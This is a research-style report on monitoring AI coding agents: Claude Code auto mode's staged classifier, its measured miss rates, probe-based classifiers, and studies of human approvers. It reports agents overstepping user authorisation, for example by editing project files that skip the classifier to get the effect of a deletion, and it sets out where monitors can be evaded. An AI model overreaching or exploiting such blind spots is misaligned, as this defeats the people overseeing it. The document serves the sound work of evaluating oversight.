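Operators can pay more to shorten some of this delay. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured a small language model on one Nvidia B300 data-centre processor. With a single user, the model took 2.15 milliseconds to write each token. With 16 users sharing the processor, each waited 6.35 milliseconds per token, but the energy used per token fell by about two thirds. At those speeds, 500 tokens of reasoning would take 1.1 seconds for a single user and 3.2 seconds for each of the 16. A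 monitor that checks actions after the fact can use the slower, cheaper setting without delaying the agent.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for Exstill, a company designing a competing chip. They estimate that the chip would return safety verdicts in a millisecond or less, but nobody has manufactured it yet.

### How auto mode keeps its checks cheap

Claude Code's auto mode reduces the number of checks, the amount of text in each check and the amount of reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out what happens to a tool call:

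1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, are on an allowlist and run immediately. Commands that match the user's own standing rules also run, but auto mode sets aside rules that would let almost any code through, such as blanket permission for Python scripts.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder run without a check, because the developer can review them through version control.
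3. Everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. This group includes shell commands, web requests and the launch of subagents, which are further agents that the main one starts. A quick filter answers with one token, yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the call, the same model reads the same text again and reasons before it gives a verdict. Only the final instruction has changed, so nearly all the text is already in the cache.
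5. A blocked call doesn't run. The agent receives the reason and may try a safer route. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. If there is no screen on which to ask, it ends the process.

The classifier reads a stripped transcript, with the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but without the agent's own prose or the results of its tools. Anthropic chose this mainly for security, so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision and hostile instructions in a web page can't reach the classifier through a tool result. When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Removing the user's messages from the stripped transcript too produced the fewest misses, but the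 classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

We can estimate how much each choice saves by assuming that 120 of the 200 calls in the long session are file reads or project edits, and that user messages and tool calls make up a tenth of the text. The classifier's rules take up 5,000 tokens, each reasoned verdict takes 500, and the quick filter flags seven calls.

| Design | Full-price equivalent | Share of the agent's bill |
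|---|---|---|
| Check all 200 calls against the full trajectory | 3.3 million | 92% |
| Check only 80 calls | 1.5 million | 41% |
| Check 80 calls against a stripped transcript | 0.15 million | 4% |
| The same, plus the rules and reasoning on all 80 calls | 0.39 million | 11% |
| The same, plus the rules and reasoning on seven calls | 0.22 million | 6% |

In this example, checking every risky action beforehand takes less computation than reading the whole session once afterward. Stripping the transcript produces the largest proportional saving, although Anthropic chose to do it mainly for other reasons. The staged design also shortens the wait. If the filter takes one second per call and reasoning takes five, the checks take about two minutes in total, compared with almost seven if the classifier reasoned about all 80 calls.

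Sessions with many subagents would use more computing, because the classifier checks each task when the main agent hands it to a subagent, then reviews the subagent's whole history of actions before the results go back.

### What the classifier misses

Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go.

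| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removes most false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous calls that the filter caught, and it can't recover those the filter missed. This trade-off makes sense when people have to review the flags. For the company with 60,000 calls an hour, the filter alone would raise about 5,100 flags an hour, enough to keep 255 reviewers busy at three minutes per flag. With reasoning added, 12 reviewers would be enough.

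The 17% figure comes from about nine misses among 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample consists of actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to spot.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to correct this, but the drawbacks of every fix outweighed its benefits. It advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

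According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that worked. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On a separate set that Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

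The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than memorise the examples. However, Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate doesn't apply to real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses. The miss rate was 11% on a separate set of dangerous commands, which Anthropic also showed to 1,053 human testers.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no permission checks, only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against newer Claude models, so the test measures the models' own resistance more than auto mode's protection. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the results but wanted more independent confirmation. In August 2026 a researcher reported a working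 attack on auto mode.

### Why another test found an 81% miss rate

Ji and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested auto mode independently in April 2026. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests varied in how clearly they named the target, how many things they could affect and how much was at stake. A fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised in each request.

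The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 and let 115 through, which is the 81% miss rate. Of those 115, 51 were edits to project files, which skip the classifier by design, and the other 64 were actions the classifier examined and cleared. Of the actions it examined, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

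Ji and colleagues say their figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Their test puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. For example, the agent may be asked to cancel one stale job among several with similar names that it must not touch. Anthropic's sample contains accidental overreach from ordinary work, where permitted and forbidden targets are usually easier to tell apart. The stripped transcript probably makes the side-by-side test even harder, because the classifier receives the command to cancel a job but not the tool result that shows who owns it.

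The test environments kept lists of jobs and stored objects in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the list instead. Such an edit can have the same effect as a deletion, but the classifier never checks it. These edits would be less common in an ordinary software project, though companies do keep live settings and infrastructure definitions in project files.

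The classifier could also check edits at little extra cost. If 30 of the 120 unchecked calls in the long session were edits, checking them would raise the classifier's cost from 6% to about 8% of the agent's bill and add about half a minute of waiting. That would probably be worthwhile for a company whose project files control live systems.

The test was limited to one agent model and a single run per request in artificial environments. Another AI model judged the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April. For example, the classifier now receives information about whether a repository has uncommitted work before it evaluates a command that could discard that work. The 17% and 81% figures are both credible for the actions each one measured, but a company whose agents receive many vague maintenance requests should expect more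 misses than Anthropic's figure suggests.

### Cheaper models and probes

The most detailed measurements of the computing power used for monitoring come from systems that screen for misuse, such as requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. These systems don't look for an agent's errors, but they show how far engineers can reduce the computing needed to read everything.

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers, which screen chats for dangerous requests and answers, added 23% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates such overheads by counting the tokens that each classifier would read and write across 1,000 exchanges from Claude's chat service. An average over chats is a poor guide to long agent sessions, where rereading accounts for most of the cost.

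Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. They first had a classifier read each answer together with the question, which made it harder to fool but cost 50% more than the previous system. They then put a model about a third of the size in front of it. The small model read everything and passed on roughly 10% of the traffic:

cost of two stages = cost of the small model on everything + share passed on × cost of the large model

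This version used 28% as much compute as the previous system and performed about as well against attackers as the single large classifier. Much of the saving came from a newer large model, which alone cut compute use threefold. The small model in the first stage then accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute, so any large further saving had to come from that stage.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small model with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the monitored model's activations, the numbers that model computes while processing text. Because the model computes these anyway, the probe adds only a small calculation per token. In an example using Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter monitor needs about eight billion.

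In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, so the system uses 3.5% as much computing as the previous one. If the previous system's overhead was close to the original 23%, the new system's is less than 1%. It would have refused 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic. It also resisted attack better than the versions that used more computing, with one serious vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts, although a rate based on one event is imprecise. Probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, which helps explain why they work well together.

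Kramár and colleagues found similar savings when they screened requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. A combination that consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash only on uncertain cases had a lower measured error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Their results also show where cheap monitors fail:

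| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long inputs missed | Disguised attacks missed | Ordinary short requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 21% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model | 11% | 55% | 42% | 0.7% |
| Probe that averages over the whole input | 14% | 99% | 48% | 1.1% |
| Probe that looks for the most suspicious passage | 9% | 3% | 42% | 0.7% |

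Averaging over a very long input dilutes a short harmful passage until it disappears. This would be a serious weakness in a monitor for agents, because a dangerous command may take up one line of a session that is hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The better probe scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score. It matches Flash on short attacks and does slightly better on long ones, but it misses twice as many disguised attacks. Using a bigger model doesn't always help, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher overall error than Flash in the same test.

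Probes may not work as well on agents' mistakes. A request for help with a cyberattack is often recognisable from its wording, but a command to delete a branch looks the same whether or not the user wanted that branch deleted. Telling the two cases apart may require information missing from the model's input. A probe could still be useful as a first stage if it picked out the few actions that need closer review.

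Monitors that reason still take a lot of computing at large scale. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some of the company's launches, which adds 19% to the computing used for everything else. For subjects such as biology, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what the reasoning model reads. Its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the company's reasoning monitor.

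### Reading fewer sessions, or reading them later

A company can also have the monitor read only a sample of sessions. In the example above, reading one in ten after it ends would cost less than 1% of the agents' total bill, but the monitor would never see about nine in ten isolated accidents. Sampling is much better at finding faults that recur. If the same fault occurs in 22 sessions, there is about a 90% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. The company could then change the agent's instructions or permissions before the fault occurred again.

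Monitoring every session after the fact takes more computing, but it can use evidence that a blocking monitor doesn't have, such as the results of later tool calls. A sensible arrangement is to check irreversible actions with a blocking monitor that uses little computing, and to review the rest more fully afterwards.

### Who pays

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the auto mode classifier. It planned to do the same within about a month for Enterprise customers and for those who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider. Anthropic describes the classifier's overhead only as "a small number of extra tokens per tool call".

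These users no longer save money by turning the checks off. Anthropic, which sells the agent, now also pays for the monitor and decides how thorough it is. The company has a commercial reason to keep costs low, and customers can't easily tell if the classifier starts to process less text or use less reasoning.

A company that runs its own monitor also pays the people who read the flags. The company with 60,000 calls an hour handles the equivalent of 300 long sessions in that time. At $3 per million tokens, a staged monitor like the one in the example would cost it about $200 an hour, and the 18 seats needed to read the flags would cost $1,080. If doubling the spending on computing cut the false-positive rate from 0.4% to 0.1%, the company would need only five seats. Each hour, it would spend about $200 more on computing and $780 less on wages.

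## Experiments on people who approve agent actions

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, people stopped 14% of dangerous actions. The break-even calculation for approving every action was based on an assumed rate of 80%. At 14%, a one-minute check of every action pays for itself only if the average dangerous action costs about $110,000, instead of $18,750.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

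Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those made on the same commands by auto mode, in which an AI classifier takes the approver's place.

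The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

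If these testers had checked everything that auto mode let through, the number of commands stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943, and the other 110 would still have run.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives a more hopeful estimate for combining a fallible person with a fallible AI. It multiplies their miss rates, so if a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, together they would miss only 6%. This is correct only if the two fail independently. In Anthropic's experiment, multiplying the miss rates predicts that testers would catch 16 of the commands auto mode allowed, but they caught six. Testers refused 15% of the commands auto mode blocked and only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands it allowed seem to have been harder for testers to catch too.

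A company could instead let people make the final decision on whatever the monitor flags. If the testers had approved flagged commands as readily as unmarked ones, they would have stopped 137 of the commands the monitor caught and released 800. A warning would probably make people more careful than this calculation assumes, but the number of commands released depends heavily on whether a block stands until somebody overturns it.

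Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue explains only a small part of the misses, since testers would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 if they had kept up their early-session rate.

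### How far the result carries

With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger concern, because testers had little to lose if a command wrecked a test environment and knew less about it than developers know about their own projects. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Each tester also faced only one planted command, so the experiment can't show how people behave after missing one.

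Anthropic's article doesn't report how many different dangerous commands the testers saw. It also doesn't report how often they refused harmless ones, which matters because a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic published the result while making auto mode the default, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. Willison nevertheless accepts the point about fatigue.

The exact percentages may not hold for developers working on their own code, but a gap of 800 to six would disappear only with a very different group of people.

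The experiment compares a person and a model at the same task, approving commands before they run. This helps a company decide which of them should approve actions in the loop. The experiment doesn't measure on-the-loop supervision, so the 13.6% figure isn't evidence for or against having a team watch agents on a dashboard.

### Fewer prompts, same mistakes

Reviewers who see only rare flags might do better than Anthropic's testers, because they would have more time for each decision and a warning that something may be wrong. They might also do worse, because when 98% of flags are false alarms, as in the staffing example, they may learn that approving is nearly always right.

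*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a milder version of this arrangement. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them. One group was asked to approve each action, a second saw only actions that an AI model had flagged, and a third wrote its own rules beforehand.

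| | Every action | Flagged actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, so automatically blocking every flagged action would have stopped them all, whereas people approved 46% of them. Cutting the number of prompts by almost half saved some time but didn't visibly improve protection, and the difference between 60% and 54% is small for groups of this size. However, seven of the ten flags were correct, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when correct flags are rare.

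The third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Part of the difference may be because the wariest people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts. But the approval rate was higher for all seven actions, so writing the rules may also have made people feel already protected. Yan recruited some of this group later than the other groups, which weakens the comparison.

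All three groups blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants only had to answer prompts for about 11 minutes, and the prompts described each action in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding work. Yan's results also depend on a strict definition of overreach. In the first group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach even though many travellers would welcome it.

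Even an alert reviewer can approve a harmful command if the prompt doesn't show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved a prompt that didn't show the command's effects. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

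### Watching an agent work

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer, with 48 participants in a live web environment. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but these strategies did not improve people's ability to intervene as much once such an action was visible. Approving a plan seems to help mainly by preventing problematic actions, so a company that relies on plans still needs another way to catch the ones that occur.

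In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited the plan of an agent based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and then supervised its steps one at a time. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues report in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that involving the users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people each did eight web tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, doing eight others. Every website contained a manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Viewers could pause the recording or skip it to object. On average across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when alone and 85% when supervising.

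Much of that improvement probably came from Operator itself. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People's own judgement mattered most for those five:

| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
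| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Unnecessary account registration | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage is based on only about 11 people. The researchers found that supervisors' attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen and that they became less aware of the manipulation around it. Because participants watched recordings, the experiment tests whether people notice a problem, but not whether they can stop a live agent in time.

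People supervising agents in real time often look away. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run three tasks at once on Magentic-UI, a system for supervising a web agent. One task compared the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and guessed it, and only three participants noticed. Two people realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state, one of them only because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

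### Checking work that looks finished

People may also miss errors when the agent has stopped and they have time to look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed them but contained a hidden defect. According to the instructions, the checks covered only basic functions.

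Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They did more than the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but they often chose the wrong checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

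Skill and time were both associated with better results. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Reviewers with ten seconds per tool call can hardly do that kind of checking.

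A better display may help people spot errors faster without making their judgments more accurate. In the last of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged whether finished answers were correct. Their accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one, too small a difference to mean much among twelve people. Participants who correctly spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. However, when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement contributed to this.

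### What older research predicted

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a clock face and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises later research, which found that people become worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. Psychologists call the decline over time the vigilance decrement. It applies most directly to people on the loop, who may watch for hours without having to respond. People who review permission prompts must at least answer them, although they may do so by clicking out of habit.

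Experiments on automation bias more closely resemble the case of a person reviewing actions that a monitor has already checked. In a flight simulation published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people with a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at monitoring tasks than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to point out and followed its advice even when other, valid instruments contradicted it. By analogy, a reviewer may take an action less seriously because the monitor has cleared it. If so, the six extra catches in Anthropic's experiment might be an overestimate, because the testers had no monitor to rely on.

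Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, described a longer-term problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to deal with the failures, but the routine work was how they kept the skills to do that.

### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "Oversight degrades the overseer." People who hand work to agents get less practice at it, so they become worse at judging the result, in addition to any approval fatigue. Companies may use these users' approvals to train the next model. If tired users tend to approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training could produce more such plans and weaken review further.

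Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The second is that better tools would help. They agree, but warn that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The confidence ratings in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study support that warning. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues say this relies on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated.

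The evidence is strongest for lapses of attention and weaker for loss of skill. Some of the cited work concerns related tasks, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. That study doesn't show whether the participants would later miss an agent's errors. Other cited evidence comes from developers' own accounts of becoming less familiar with the code they review. The decline among Anthropic's testers occurred within a single session, so rest might reverse it.

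In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, more skilled programmers caught more defects, so losing programming skill would plausibly make oversight worse. But participants who often delegated work to agents did no worse than those who rarely did, and the group improved during the experiment. One session with 36 people couldn't detect a slow decline, so this is only weak evidence against one. Researchers could test this better by following reviewers for several months, planting errors in what they review and having some of them regularly do the work without an agent. Skill loss among people who oversee agents is a reasonable worry, but nobody has measured its size, and the effect on training is still a hypothesis.

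### Remedies that have been measured

Feedback on missed defects may help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the gain may come from practice. One participant also said the results made them suspect a trap.

Any alertness that reviewers gain from seeing a failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but the result suggests that an annual training exercise would do little.

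Planted test cases could give reviewers regular reminders. In the earlier staffing example, a reviewer reads about 110 flags in a shift, two of them real. Adding five harmless imitations of dangerous actions to each shift would raise the number worth stopping from two to seven. After 20 shifts, the company would have 100 test results for that reviewer, enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about ten percentage points. The company can't calculate this rate from real misses, because many of them go unnoticed. Changing only the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did, is a safe way to run such tests.

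The tests should cover different kinds of failure. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who thought a failure plausible but hadn't experienced it rated it as less noticeable than did people who had experienced it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, different work or retraining when they miss planted errors. They also warn that such testing is workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results in performance reviews.

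Independent evidence was most strongly associated with success. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants produced a test or other evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases, and fixed the defect in 26 of them. They fixed only two of the other 36. Better programmers may be more likely to think of such tests, so giving everyone a test tool wouldn't necessarily produce the same difference. Still, a reviewer who can look up who owns a branch, or run a case the agent didn't choose, may find errors that the agent's account leaves out.

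The evidence for reducing the number of prompts is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Yan's participants did no better with 10 prompts than with 18. This is consistent with a simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which used assumed rates of fatigue and found that fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were important.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation and enforced breaks, but they don't report a measured effect on people who oversee agents. Anthropic's figures suggest that rest would have limited benefit, because if the testers' rates applied, even a rested replacement would miss about five in six dangerous commands.

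## How users and companies supervise agents in daily use

People who use coding agents at work can choose how closely to supervise them, and many stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, whose Claude Code software records when users approve an action, interrupt the agent or turn off approval prompts. Anthropic sells the agent, and most of the users in its data write software, so the figures may not apply to other products or professions.

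### How habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve, which lets the agent run without any prompts, in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

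Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong (on the loop). This is plausible, because someone who approves every step can refuse the next one and so rarely needs to interrupt.

Other explanations are also possible. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approve may come from users discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from most beginners at the outset, since someone who dislikes delegating to an agent is less likely to keep using one for that long.

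Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to give the agent missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they give the agent technical context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

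A low number of interventions is just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could mean a better agent or a less attentive user.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so the user can often read the result instead of watching the work. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

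Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, it did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were requests for approval or confirmation. These questions involve a person without requiring approval for every command, but the agent has to recognise that it is unsure. The agent in the tax-fix session assumed the branch was abandoned, so it probably wouldn't have asked.

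### How a model counted the people in the loop

Anthropic also studied agents that other companies build on its models. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API, the interface through which those companies' software uses the models. Claude then classified each call, using the surrounding instructions and conversation as context.

| Claude's estimate | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| A person has some involvement, simplest tasks | 87% |
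| A person has some involvement, complex tasks | 67% |
| A person is in the loop in some way, all tasks | 73% |
| The agent has at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval | 80% |
| The action is irreversible | 0.8% |

The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic checked the labels, Claude was nearly always right when it said a call involved no person, but it sometimes said a person was involved when none was. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages could be mislabeled because it handles human writing, even though no one supervises it. Anthropic therefore treats the estimates as upper bounds. The figures could also be too low, because a company's staff may review an agent's work in systems that Anthropic can't see.

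A more basic limitation is that Anthropic can't reliably join separate API requests into sessions. One instruction from a person might lead to fifty tool calls, and Anthropic can't tell from the data whether anybody looked at the last forty-nine. The sample also mixes real work with tests, where an action such as a cryptocurrency trade may be simulated. Because Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents, agents that make many calls count for more. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the sampled calls.

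The 0.8% figure needs similar caution. It represents about 8,000 calls in the sample, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. Claude could judge only from the text around each call, so it might well have labelled the branch deletion in the tax-fix session as reversible. A company that plans to review only irreversible actions should count them in its own systems before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

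The drop from 87% to 67% is consistent with the pattern in Claude Code. People seem to be least involved when the agent has the most decisions to make. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who approve less often, may bring more of the complex tasks.

### Do people read the prompts they approve?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve prompts without reading them.

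The approval rate alone can't show that users are inattentive. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command. A user who read everything and refused only dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of prompts, while one who stopped only 14% of the dangerous commands, as testers did in Anthropic's experiment, would approve 99.99%. Real users refuse about 30 prompts in 1,000, so nearly all their refusals must be for other reasons, such as disliking the agent's approach. Those refusals suggest that people read at least some prompts. The experiment is much better evidence of inattention because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous.

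Users are far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. People probably read plans more carefully, since plans are in plain language and don't appear dozens of times a day. A rejection may only mean that the user wants changes, though. Developers often disagree about how to design a feature, but few have strong views about a command that lists files.

The 97% figure also excludes actions that ran without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns prompts off. About 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run automatically, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

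Some of these rules allow more than they appear to. Anthropic found that 5% of users had rules allowing any shell command and another 43% had rules allowing any command to a program such as Python, though it is unclear from its wording whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. The user still sees prompts for other commands and may feel in the loop, but the agent can avoid those prompts by running a script.

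For many users, then, the practical alternative to an automated check is no check, which is a good argument for a default such as auto mode. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. Future usage figures will be weaker evidence of how people would choose to supervise an agent, because many will keep whatever setting they are given.

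### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in ordinary sessions from May and June 2026, comparing sessions where users approved actions by hand with sessions in auto mode. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on both the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to live systems, such as deleting rows from a production database. At that level or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

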